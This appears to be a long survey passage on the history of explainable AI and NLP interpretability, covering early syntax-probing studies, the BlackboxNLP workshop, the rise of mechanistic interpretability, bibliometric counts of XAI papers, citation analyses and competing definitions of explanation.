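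Public funding continued in Germany, where the research centre TRR 318, "Constructing Explainability", opened in July 2021 as DARPA's programme was finishing. Paderborn University's record of *TRR 318* includes work on explanation as a social practice, in which the person receiving an explanation helps shape it, and SHAP-IQ, a method that extends Shapley values to combinations of features. For "not a good film", SHAP-IQ could give the pair "not" and "good" its own score. According to Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2*, the centre's second phase runs from January 2026 to June 2029. TRR 318 (2026) has announced its fourth conference, on "Scaffolding Social XAI", for March 2027.

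Large language models have made it harder to serve the users DARPA originally had in mind. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) argue that opening the black box is becoming less feasible for people who are not AI experts, and that researchers should start from what those people need instead of from the algorithm. Some recent work moves much further from engineering. *Emergent, not Immanent* (2026), a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, uses Karen Barad's philosophy to examine the assumptions behind XAI methods and tries out its proposals on a text-to-music interface.

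Although XAI has conferences and research centres, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) find that none of its techniques has won general acceptance in more than ten years of work. In *The explainability of AI in the era of deep learning*, written for the research lab of France's data-protection authority, they hypothesise that XAI sits on the border between the core of AI development and the public, and that conflicting demands from the two sides discourage researchers from building shared scientific foundations. DARPA's programme fits that description fairly well. It began with one kind of user in 2016, but by 2021 its methods were supposed to serve engineers debugging a classifier, soldiers relying on it and regulators reviewing it.

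## Workshops, conference tracks and online forums: how NLP interpretability became a research field

While DARPA's teams worked on explanations for analysts and drone operators, NLP researchers were studying similar networks to find out how much grammar those networks had learned.

### Testing networks for grammar

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because its subject is "keys", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A program that matched each verb to the noun just before it would write "is". Choosing the correct form requires identifying the subject, and linguists cite such sentences as evidence that people organise words into nested phrases.

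In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) tested whether a network with no built-in grammar could do the same. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common design before the transformer, which processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running record of the earlier words. They collected about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia, cut each sentence off just before a present-tense verb, and trained a small LSTM on 9% of them to predict whether the verb was singular or plural.

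The LSTM was wrong on only 0.83% of the test sentences, but most of them were easy, often because the subject was right next to the verb. Even a version that was given only the common nouns was wrong on just 4.2%. The hard sentences have nouns like "cabinet" between the subject and the verb, with the opposite number from the subject. With four such nouns, the LSTM was wrong 17.6% of the time and the noun-only versions were wrong up to 84% of the time, which is much worse than guessing. The LSTM had evidently learned to use the other words in the sentence to find the subject, though not reliably.

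The network also had help, because it was trained only to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural. When Linzen and colleagues trained a network only to predict the next word, it did worse than chance on the hard cases. They concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to teach this kind of grammar. About two years later, in 2018, Gulordava and colleagues obtained high accuracy from LSTMs trained only on next-word prediction in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian, as *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) describes.

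Research questions, rather than user complaints, motivated these studies. Linzen and colleagues wanted to know whether such a network was a plausible model of how children learn language, and whether translation systems needed extra training on grammar. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) gives a more general reason why linguistic questions came first. Older NLP systems used features that people had defined, such as parts of speech and syntactic categories, and a developer could at least in principle check how much weight the system gave to each. Neural networks went from raw text to an answer without these predefined features, so much of the new research looked for the old linguistic concepts inside the networks.

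Jeffrey Elman had used the approach around 1990, when he trained small recurrent networks on artificial sentences and found that words of the same category produced similar activations. Belinkov and Glass note that his methods, including plotting activations over time and clustering them, were still in use almost thirty years later. Explaining individual predictions, the central task of XAI, was still a minor one in NLP at the end of 2018. Belinkov and Glass mention trust and accountability as reasons to study NLP models, but they describe this task as "relatively under-explored" and call for more work on it because the public was demanding explanations.

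### What NLP borrowed and what it added

The most visible loan from computer vision was the saliency map, which shades each pixel of an image according to how strongly the classifier's output depends on it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, adapted it to text. A network represents each word as a list of numbers $e$. If $S_c$ is the network's score for a class $c$, such as "negative review", the saliency of each number in the list is

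$$S(e) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e}\right|,$$

the size of the change in the score when that number changes very slightly. For "I hate the movie", three different recurrent networks all gave the highest saliency to "hate".

Li and colleagues studied a linguistic question, how a network builds the meaning of a phrase from its words, and negation was one of their main examples. When they plotted the networks' representations of short phrases, "not good" appeared among the negative words, as expected, but "not bad" was also closer to the negative words than to the positive ones. This asymmetry, which linguists had already described in human language, suggests that the networks had not simply learned to reverse the meaning of whatever follows "not".

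They also found a sentence on which saliency was misleading. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network's saliency map highlighted only the second clause. Yet the network rated the whole sentence very negative and the second clause alone positive, so the first clause must have decided the result despite its low scores. They attributed this to the method, since a derivative describes only tiny changes and is a rough guide to a highly non-linear model.

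Other tools came from vision too, including Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, the Berlin team's heatmap method. Some needed substantial changes because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by tiny amounts. NLP researchers also drew on linguistics and psychology. They labelled text with grammatical categories and trained probes to predict those categories from a network's activations. They revived the test suites of the 1990s, collections of sentences written to check one phenomenon at a time, and copied experimental designs that psycholinguists had developed for studying people. Some researchers trained networks on tiny artificial languages whose rules they knew completely.

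### BlackboxNLP and the ACL track

NLP interpretability researchers got their own meeting in October 2018, when the first BlackboxNLP workshop was held at EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences. Its organisers, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, report in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019) that they received 75 submissions and that more than 600 conference attendees signed up. They had good reason to present the workshop as a success, but this is less of a concern with simple counts.

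Mario Giulianelli and colleagues won the best-paper award for a study of subject-verb agreement. They trained a probe to read from an LSTM's activations whether the subject was singular or plural. When the probe was wrong, they adjusted the activations to move its output toward the correct answer, then let the network continue. The network then predicted the right verb form more often, which showed that it was using the information. The study tested a causal claim about a language model's internals seventeen months before the first publication in what became mechanistic interpretability.

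Some doubts that later became prominent also appeared at this first meeting. Zhang and Bowman showed that probes could recover parts of speech fairly accurately from an untrained network with random parameters, a problem that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks addressed a year later. Alishahi and colleagues complained that researchers had no agreed way to judge an analysis method, and warned against mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one.

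The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which organises NLP's best-known conference, gave the subject a permanent place in the programme for 2020. ACL's *The First Call for Papers is Out!* introduced a separate track for ethics and one called "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP", which it presented with the words: "We're pushing performance boundaries. Let's get smarter from it." In their *ACL2020 Program Co-Chairs Report*, Chai, Schluter and Tetreault (2020) justify the interpretability track by the need to understand how the best models behave, and don't mention the people those models affect.

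A track matters because it has its own chairs and reviewers, so a paper about what a model has learned no longer has to compete as a contribution to translation or parsing. In its first year the track accepted 29 of 95 submissions (30.5%), compared with 22.7% for the whole conference. The higher rate might reflect better papers or more sympathetic reviewers, but it's not possible to tell which from these figures.

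### Olah's "mechanistic" and the saliency maps

In the same year, a different group began using the word "mechanistic" for its work on image classifiers. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), the most detailed history of the term, attributes it to Chris Olah, who then led interpretability research at OpenAI. It also describes machine learning at the time as centered on images. At ICML 2020, a general machine-learning conference, over three times as many papers cited the leading computer-vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Most people in machine learning took interpretability to mean saliency maps, and confidence in them was falling.

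Olah explained the choice of word in social media posts in 2024. A senior colleague at Google Brain, put off by saliency maps, had remarked that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade such people to consider a different kind of work. Olah was recalling events from several years earlier, but the account fits what the group published. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes most interpretability research as seeking simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. It proposes instead to study individual neurons and the connections between them, for thousands of hours if necessary.

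Olah and colleagues' main example is a family of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at a different angle. They traced how the network builds these neurons from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers, and they call such a group of connected parts a circuit. To test their understanding, they replaced the trained weights with ones they wrote by hand from their description of the circuit, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. A saliency map can't be tested this way because it doesn't describe an algorithm to rebuild. They published the article in the online journal Distill and invited readers to join the project on the journal's Slack, a chat service.

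Olah and several colleagues then moved to the AI company Anthropic and began studying language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, as an attempt to reverse engineer a transformer's computations, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. They studied small transformers, with at most two layers and no MLPs, and found attention heads that they named induction heads. An attention head is one of several units that carry out a layer's attention step in parallel. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head locates what followed the earlier "A" and raises the probability that "B" comes next.

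Elhage and colleagues were motivated by safety. They worried that developers kept discovering harmful behaviours in large models long after training them, and hoped that reverse engineering might reveal such problems in advance, perhaps even in models not yet built. They also wrote that language models had so far had no project comparable to the earlier work on vision. That claim is defensible if it refers to reading whole algorithms from a model's weights. By 2019, though, NLP researchers had already looked inside transformers, linking particular attention heads to syntax and testing the link by intervention. The paper acknowledges that many of its points already appear in other papers.

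### Two communities and four meanings

Circuit analysis had departed from earlier work in vision, but in language, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it continued what NLP researchers were already doing. Many of the people who took it up came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They were drawn by the argument that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding them could reduce the danger. From 2021, a training programme called MATS became a common way to enter the field.

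Until mid-2023, most of this community's work appeared on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. A few members opposed any publication because they feared it would help developers build more dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers therefore didn't know the community existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe suspect that some of the newcomers saw no NLP researchers on the forums and assumed that NLP researchers weren't interested.

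The label became hard to apply because the methods had no clear boundary. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Anthropic paper, wrote a popular guide in 2022 in which he avoided a strict definition of mechanistic interpretability and said only that it "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He classed activation patching as mechanistic but excluded ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a model, even though ROME uses activation patching. He also credited the ROME paper with inventing patching, but other researchers had published the technique in 2020, some of them at the third BlackboxNLP workshop in a study of how models handle negation.

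Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The narrow technical meaning covers research that finds causal mechanisms in a model's intermediate representations, and the broad technical meaning covers any description of a model's internals. The narrow cultural meaning covers any research by the community that grew up around Olah's work. The broad cultural meaning covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

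| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Giulianelli's corrected activations (2018) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A probe without intervention, by an NLP group | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| LIME | No | No | No | Yes |

Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet it, since they account for only one step of that path.

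NLP researchers objected when the newcomers began submitting to academic conferences. In 2023 Belinkov complained that a paper on controlling language models through their internal representations had ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". NLP researchers had already learned that a probe can succeed without the model using what it finds. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that newer tools have the same weakness, including sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large number of simpler components. They add that the reading lists in popular tutorials for newcomers began with work from 2021 or 2022, so a student could easily miss the earlier research.

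The newcomers also had a good case. Belinkov and Glass had acknowledged in 2018 that most NLP analysis found correlations and seldom measured how a representation affected the output. The circuits programme focused on that problem. The work on induction heads also went beyond earlier studies of attention by explaining how pairs of heads interact, and Saphra and Wiegreffe report that it excited NLP researchers. The newcomers studied polysemanticity more intensely than the NLP researchers who had already noticed it. They also brought people and money, and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do most good, have given millions of dollars in grants for this research. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with interpretability's new popularity.

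As mechanistic interpretability became popular, NLP researchers began to call their own work mechanistic, because supervisors needed students and students needed grants. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe this with some irony under the heading "We are all mechanistic now". Their account suggests that some of the apparent agreement among researchers was a response to incentives.

Both authors took part in the history they describe. Saphra presented work at the first BlackboxNLP workshop, and Wiegreffe co-wrote one of the best-known papers in NLP's dispute over attention. Their sympathies show in how much space they give to NLP's precedents. They sorted papers into the two communities by the lead authors' background and connections, which takes an insider's judgement. Much of their evidence of conflict comes from individual social media posts, which show that prominent people were annoyed but not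 how common the feeling was. However, Olah, Nanda and Belinkov all commented on the article before publication, and anyone can check the dates of the earlier papers. The claim that the newcomers rediscovered older methods is therefore better supported than the claim of a community-wide feud.

### After the dispute

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, treat mechanistic interpretability as a branch of XAI, although Olah chose the term to escape the reputation of XAI's most familiar method. They write that the clash led to a productive dialogue in which each side re-examined its methods, but their account largely follows Saphra and Wiegreffe, so it adds little independent evidence. They also say that AI safety was the common goal of both communities, which does not fit the studies of 2016 to 2018, when Linzen and colleagues, for example, were interested in children and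 translation systems.

Co-authorship is better evidence of a merger. Fazl Barez, an organiser of a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, wrote a survey with 26 co-authors, including Saphra and Yanai Elazar, who helped develop amnesic probing in NLP. The survey covers methods up to mid-2026 and describes scattered communities that increasingly converged under the name "mechanistic interpretability". It also extends the field's history back to Elman and to Geoffrey Hinton's work of 1986, thereby including precedents that NLP researchers had accused the newcomers of ignoring.

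Researchers still disagree about what "mechanistic" means. Barez and colleagues use it only for work that examines a model's internals and tests a causal claim by intervention, so probing alone doesn't qualify. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka observe that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic, and their taxonomy includes a category for methods that only observe. Reviewers and readers therefore still can't tell from the label whether a paper contains a causal test.

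Mechanistic and NLP researchers have been slow to adopt the same publishing habits. In 2023 BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel on the divide, and Belinkov publicly asked them to submit to NLP conferences. A year later Saphra and Wiegreffe found that mechanistic researchers still preferred general machine-learning conferences and their own workshops. NLP researchers remained more likely to use linguistics and formal language theory. The 2026 survey still relies on so much informally published work that its overview chart uses different colours for formal publications and research without peer review.

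Barez and colleagues think the important disagreements are now about what the research is for. One group wants tools that work soon, such as monitors that read a model's activations for signs of trouble, and will accept an incomplete understanding of how the model computes. The survey cites Nanda for this position. Another group wants a complete causal account, even if that takes a lot of resources. Others study how abilities form during training, or whether models can report accurately on their own internals. Many researchers on all sides have assumed that understanding a model better will make it safer, an assumption Barez and colleagues describe as largely untested.

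## Publication and citation counts: how fast the research grew

No register of XAI papers exists, so each study that counts them has to choose a database and search terms. Published totals range from 1,521 to 13,961. The studies agree much more closely on when the growth began than on the size of the field. Counting is easier in NLP, where ACL and EMNLP have had a separate track for interpretability papers since 2020.

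### How one collection reached 5,199 papers

Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, describes a count in enough detail for a reader to follow the arithmetic. Jacovi wanted to include any article on developing, implementing or using explanations of AI systems, even if its authors called the work something else. A keyword search can't apply such a definition directly, so the collection grew in steps:

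1. Jacovi searched titles and abstracts in Semantic Scholar, a free database of research papers, for 20 terms such as "explainability", "feature attribution" and "saliency". This produced 3,101 papers.
2. Reading lists that other researchers had compiled added 766.
3. Jacovi went through the 2,000 works that these papers cited most often and picked out the XAI papers by hand, which added 648.
4. A program followed the citations and references of every paper in the collection, kept the ones that met the keyword rule from the first step, and repeated this until nothing new turned up. This added 709.
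5. Jacovi removed 25 papers that did not belong.

That leaves 5,199. (One line of the paper has 5,119, evidently a slip.)

A paper could be included by keyword only if it matched at least two of the 20 terms, because Jacovi had trouble filtering the papers that matched only one. For example, "saliency" is also a term in research on human vision, and "Xai" is a personal name. With two matches required, 99 of 100 randomly chosen papers were about XAI.

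The keyword rule favours papers whose abstracts explicitly mention explainable AI. An abstract containing the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)" passes, while one that mentions interpretability once and then discusses probes or circuits does not. "Probing" and "mechanistic" are not among the 20 terms, so much NLP interpretability research could enter the collection only through the reading lists or the hand-picked citations. The 99% figure covers only papers wrongly included. The best evidence about papers wrongly left out is that the later steps supplied about two-fifths of the collection. The first search missed the 709 papers from step 4 although they satisfied the keyword rule.

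### Growth outside computer science

Computer science dominates the collection, so the overall growth curve is practically that of computer science. When Jacovi left computer science out, the largest relative increases came in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The number of XAI papers in medicine grew exponentially, with jumps in the same three years, and the jumps remained when Jacovi left out medicine as well. The collection method favours computer science, so it is unlikely to have caused the growth in other fields. The 2016 jump is the least certain of the three, because Jacovi treats that year as an outlier in the data on collaboration between fields. Apart from that year, the share of papers with authors from at least two disciplines rose.

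Jacovi also compared citations between fields and found that XAI papers in computer science cite XAI papers in psychology and mathematics more often than the reverse. In medicine, XAI papers mostly cite computer science rather than being cited by it. This is probably because computer scientists take ideas about explanation from psychologists, while medical researchers take finished methods from computer scientists. Researchers outside XAI cite XAI work in biology, engineering and law relatively often, while XAI papers in philosophy, psychology and business receive more of their citations from within XAI.

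A diagram of disciplines makes some of these links look stronger than they are. A single article, "Accountable Algorithms", receives 44.4% of the citations that XAI papers in computer science make to law. The percentages Jacovi lists for the other legal works are consistent with a total of as few as 54 citations. In economics, two titles, one of them "The Shapley value", account for almost 89% of the citations from outside the discipline. The collection also contains "Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression", a statistics paper from 1977. An inclusive definition of XAI covers tools decades older than the name, so citations to those tools count as XAI's influence.

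### Why the totals differ

The choice of search terms mattered even more when the field was small. In an early count, *A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field*, about a third of XAI contributions came from fuzzy logic researchers. Fuzzy logic lets a statement be partly true, so a program can apply a rule such as "if the fever is high, the risk is serious" without a sharp cut-off for "high". People can read such rules, and researchers who build fuzzy systems had been discussing interpretability for years. The paper's keywords include "Understandability" and "Interpretable Fuzzy Systems", neither of which is among Jacovi's search terms.

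Fuzzy logic has since lost its prominence. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) lists the ten most-cited papers in its data, and none is about fuzzy logic. It also summarises two earlier counts, by Sharma and colleagues (2024) and Celepkolu and colleagues (2025). *Security and Privacy in Explainable AI* (Matos, Lousã and Morais, 2025) covers only XAI research on security and privacy.

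| Study | Database | Subject | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinivasa and colleagues | OpenAlex | XAI | 1,521 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Scopus | XAI | 4,781 |
| Jacovi | Semantic Scholar | XAI | 5,199 |
| Matos and colleagues | The Lens | XAI with security or privacy | 8,099 |
| Celepkolu and colleagues | Web of Science | XAI | 13,961 |

In the table, XAI research on security and privacy has more papers than Jacovi counted for the whole field. This is partly because nearly three-quarters of the papers that Matos and colleagues counted date from 2023 or later, after Jacovi had stopped collecting. Loose matching probably explains the rest. Matos and colleagues' search accepted any paper with an XAI term and a word such as "security" or "privacy", and nobody checked by hand whether the results were relevant. When they mapped which keywords occur together, the security and privacy terms were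 at the edge of the map, behind medical imaging and general machine learning, as might be expected if many of the papers mention security or privacy only in passing.

The smallest total, from Shrinivasa and colleagues, has the opposite problem. They began with exactly 3,000 records and discarded about half as duplicates, incomplete or irrelevant. The round number suggests that they downloaded a fixed quantity instead of everything that matched. Papers in their final set average 123 citations, far more than a typical research paper, so the sample probably leans towards well-known work. Yet the SHAP paper is not among their ten most-cited papers, though Jacovi found that XAI researchers in computer science cite it more than any other computer-science paper except LIME. The search or the database must have missed the SHAP paper or most of its citations.

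The studies differ on the leading countries as well as on the total. Shrinivasa and colleagues name the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany as the top contributors. Celepkolu and colleagues, according to their own summary, rank the United States and China first.

Researchers have also changed the label they use. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) reports Scopus counts of papers that use "machine learning" together with either "interpretable" or "explainable". The "interpretable" papers came first, but "explainable" papers have outnumbered them each year since 2022. A search for "explainable" alone therefore shows faster growth than a search for both words would. Some of XAI's apparent growth may come from researchers giving a newer name to work they would have done anyway.

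### Was it faster than AI as a whole?

The studies disagree on the total number of papers but show a similar pattern of growth. Sharma and colleagues date the rise in XAI publications from 2018. Shrinivasa and colleagues found few papers before 2018, a slow rise from 2019 and a steep one after 2020. Matos and colleagues counted 23 papers in 2017, 73 in 2018 and 323 in 2020. The three studies used different databases and search terms, so the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence.

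Growth rates are much less reliable. Matos and colleagues report an annual rate of 59.7%, which follows from the first and last years of their series, 3 papers in 2010 and 3,367 in 2025:

$$\left(\frac{3367}{3}\right)^{1/15} - 1 \approx 0.597.$$

Growth has been uneven in recent years. One study's count of papers rose by 6% in 2023, 54% in 2024 and 120% in 2025. Shrinivasa and colleagues instead found a decline in 2025, which they attributed to databases that had not yet added all the recent papers. The 2025 figures are therefore best not used until the databases are complete.

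Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science for the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" and found 934 publications for 2022, 1,274 for 2023 and 1,963 for 2024, an average increase of about 45% a year. For "mechanistic interpretability", they found 3, 9 and 23 publications in the same years. The counts for mechanistic interpretability are far too low, because Web of Science mostly indexes journals and conference proceedings and so misses the forums and company websites where much of this work appeared.

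These counts don't include the total number of AI papers in the same database each year, so they can't show directly whether XAI grew faster than AI as a whole. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), which covers 13 leading AI conferences from 2000 to 2024, allows an indirect comparison. The number of authors at those conferences began to climb in 2015 and peaked in 2023. In 2024, the number of explainable AI papers in Web of Science rose by 54%. This suggests that XAI grew faster, but it compares authors at a few selective conferences with papers in thousands of journals.

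*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* makes a narrower comparison that avoids that mismatch, with all counts taken from Scopus. Engineers often replace a slow simulation, for example of airflow over a wing, with a surrogate model, a quick approximation that learns from the simulation's results. The number of papers on surrogate models and simulations rose steadily, roughly in line with scientific publishing in general. Papers that combined surrogate models with the terms "interpretable" or "explainable" were rare until about 2018, after which their number grew noticeably faster. In this area, at least, interest in explanation grew faster than the subject as a whole.

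XAI very probably grew faster than AI in percentage terms from 2018 to 2024, but these data are not enough to determine how much faster. Almost any new field grows faster than its parent while it is small, so the difference is less impressive than it sounds.

### Interpretability papers at ACL and EMNLP

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) used conference tracks rather than keywords to sort papers for part of their work. They combined an opinion survey with a citation analysis, which started from the 9,248 papers in ACL and EMNLP proceedings between 2018 and 2023. They used Semantic Scholar to add every paper that these cited or that cited them. The resulting network has 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations.

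The two conferences together accepted 90 papers on interpretability and analysis in 2020 and 160 in 2023, a rise of 77.8%, or about 21% a year. None of the other 16 tracks that existed in both years grew as fast. This is better evidence than the XAI totals, since all the tracks competed for space at the same two conferences, but the comparison leaves out new tracks, such as the one for large language models. Mosbach and colleagues also had to merge tracks whose names changed, and they counted an EMNLP 2023 track called "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models" as interpretability. The 160 could therefore include papers on better language modelling, and the true rise may be somewhat smaller.

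Later figures are patchy. *ACL 2025 Opens Amid a Deepening Shift in Global NLP Research Participation* (Joanne, 2025), a post on a forum about peer review, reports that interpretability and analysis made up 6.4% of the main track at ACL 2025. The post does not specify whether this is a share of submitted or accepted papers. According to the official proceedings (ACL, 2025), ACL received 8,360 submissions and accepted 1,699 for the main conference, so 6.4% would be about 535 submissions or 109 accepted papers. The figure is more likely a share of accepted papers, because the post lists it under the main track.

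ACL's *The 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2025), the EMNLP proceedings, lists 1,811 main-conference papers but does not break them down by track. If interpretability had the same 6.4% share there, the two conferences would have accepted about 225 such papers in 2025, compared with 160 two years earlier. This estimate relies on that assumption and on a forum post. The category had also changed again. EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers* for 2025 names the topic "Interpretability, Model Editing, Transparency, and Explainability", so papers on changing the information stored in a model now fall under the same heading as papers on understanding the model.

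The special theme of the 2026 ACL conference was "Explainability of NLP Models". ACL (2026) reports 124 submissions to the theme track, of which 29 were accepted to the main conference and 27 to Findings, a second tier of accepted papers. The main-conference acceptance rate was 23% for the theme track, against 19% for all submissions. The number of theme submissions is a fairly modest sign of enthusiasm, because the previous year's theme, generalisation, drew 128 when the conference received 8,360 submissions in total, compared with 12,148 in 2026.

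The theme papers are in addition to those in the regular track, for which the 2026 chairs published no count. On its *Main Conference* page, ACL told authors that the theme was distinct from "Interpretability and analysis of models" but then asked for theme papers on the internal workings of models, which many people would send to the regular track. Some authors must have chosen between the two somewhat arbitrarily, so it would be wrong either to add all 29 theme papers to the earlier series or to leave them all out.

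### Citation success and centrality

Average citation counts are a poor way to compare groups of papers because a few papers collect so many of the citations. In the XAI data of Shrinivasa and colleagues, ten papers out of 1,521 hold 24% of them. Mosbach and colleagues therefore used the citation success index (CSI), the probability that a random paper from group $A$ has more citations than a random paper from group $B$. One compares every paper in $A$ with every paper in $B$:

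$$\text{CSI}(A,B) = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which the paper from } A \text{ has more citations}}{|A| \times |B|}.$$

Suppose that three papers in $A$ have 5, 6 and 7 citations and three in $B$ have 1, 2 and 300. The paper with 300 citations raises the average in $B$ to 101, against 6 in $A$, but it affects only the three pairs that include it. The paper from $A$ has more citations in the other six of the nine pairs, so the index is 67%.

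Interpretability papers attract more citations than most NLP papers, but not consistently or by a wide margin. Mosbach and colleagues compared papers from the same year and found that a 2023 interpretability paper had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a machine translation paper, a 70.6% chance against a sentiment analysis paper and a 50.2% chance against a question answering paper. The chance was below 50% against only two tracks, ethics (45.8%) and large language models (29.1%). For 2021 papers, it was below 50% against nine of the seventeen tracks with a score.

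The other measure, betweenness centrality, is about position in the network. If a translation paper cites a probing study, which in turn cites a paper on syntax, the probing study is a bridge between the other two. For a paper $v$,

$$BC(v) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{s \neq v \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}},$$

where $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths between papers $s$ and $t$, $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$, and $P$ is the number of pairs. The median interpretability paper scored 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second only to papers on large language models, at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷. The values are tiny because a network of this size has billions of pairs, and only their order matters here.

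Mosbach and colleagues found a correlation of 0.328 between centrality and citation counts, so the two measures overlap only partly. But a paper's position on a short path between other papers does not prove that any idea travelled along that path. A paper on how models work in general may be cited in the introduction to work on almost any topic, and those citations alone would make it a bridge.

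### Many outside citations, fewer signs of influence

Mosbach and colleagues argue that most citations to interpretability papers come from outside the subfield, in response to critics who say the research has little effect on how people build NLP systems. About 176,000 papers in the citation network had no ACL or EMNLP track to indicate their subject, so they trained a classifier to predict it from titles and abstracts. On papers that two of them had labelled by hand, the classifier produced no false positives but identified only 42% of the interpretability papers.

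They think this error makes their positive results conservative. But it inflates the share of citations from outside interpretability research, because when the classifier misses an interpretability paper that cites another one, the citation is counted as an outside one. Their check on ACL and EMNLP papers alone, where the tracks are known, is more reliable. There, 846 of the 2,283 citations to interpretability papers came from other interpretability papers, and the remaining 63% came from outside.

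In this check, most citations to interpretability papers still come from outside the subfield, which is expected because interpretability papers make up only about 5% of the ACL and EMNLP papers in the network. They supply 37% of these citations, so they cite one another far more than their numbers alone would suggest. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the subfield does not stand out from other tracks in its share of outside citations. The differences between the citing tracks are more informative. Interpretability work received 11.2% of the references in papers on large language models, compared with 1.3% in papers on sentiment analysis.

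Mosbach and colleagues also examined the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, which are mostly well-known datasets, models and methods. Semantic Scholar labels a citation "highly influential" when its software classifies the cited work as important to the citing paper. By that label, interpretability research had strongly influenced 22 of the 50 papers. They conclude that the most successful work in NLP acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them.

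This is compatible with the 63%, because thousands of ordinary papers can cite interpretability research while the few that change the field get their main ideas elsewhere. The labels for citation purpose fit this reading, since other researchers cite the leading interpretability papers most often as background, less often for a method, and least often to compare results. The critics are still wrong if they mean that nobody builds on the work, since Mosbach and colleagues found 456 papers outside the subfield that were strongly influenced by one of its ten most-cited papers. More than a third of the 456 proposed a new method. It is harder to judge whether 22 out of 50 is a poor score without the same figure for areas such as machine translation or syntax.

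Citations have recently become weaker evidence that anyone has read the cited work. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) examined more than 17,000 papers from the NLP conferences ACL, EMNLP and NAACL in 2024 and 2025, and found that almost 300 contained at least one reference to a paper that does not exist. The ACL 2026 chairs found such references in over 100 papers they had already accepted, and rejected those papers. The effect on citation statistics is still small, because fewer than 2% of the papers in the first study had an invented reference, and an invented reference does not add to a real paper's count. But these references show that some authors now submit reference lists they have not checked, and the real papers on those lists still gain citations.

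Even a careful citation may be a criticism. Saliency methods that researchers came to distrust continued to be cited in papers that showed their flaws. These databases also miss most practical use. A bank can run SHAP on every loan application without adding to SHAP's citation count, and an engineer who uses a probe to find a fault may fix it without writing a paper that cites the method.

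## Conceptual analysis: competing definitions of explanation and interpretability

Choosing search terms for a count of XAI papers is difficult because researchers have never agreed on what the terms mean. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) lists 17 words, from "intelligibility" to "sensemaking", that authors often use interchangeably and without defining them. Some authors distinguish "explainability" from "interpretability", but they disagree on what the difference is.

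### Where authors draw the line

Three papers from 2026 distinguish interpretability from explainability in different ways. For Kancharla, interpretability is how easily a person can understand a model's internal workings, while explainability covers methods that give some insight into the model from outside. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, use "interpretability" for research on how language models operate in general and "explainability" for research on why a model produced a particular output. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, in *Position*, reserve "interpretable" for models designed so that people can follow them and use "explainability" for everything researchers do to a finished model.

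Applied strictly, these rules give different labels to the same work:

| Work | Internal or external | How or why | Built in or added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores for one film review | Explainability | Explainability | Explainability |
| A circuit traced through a language model | Interpretability | Interpretability | Explainability |
| Patching to find the cause of one output | Interpretability | Explainability | Explainability |
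| A short scoring rule that people can read | Interpretability | Depends on what the reader asks of it | Interpretability |

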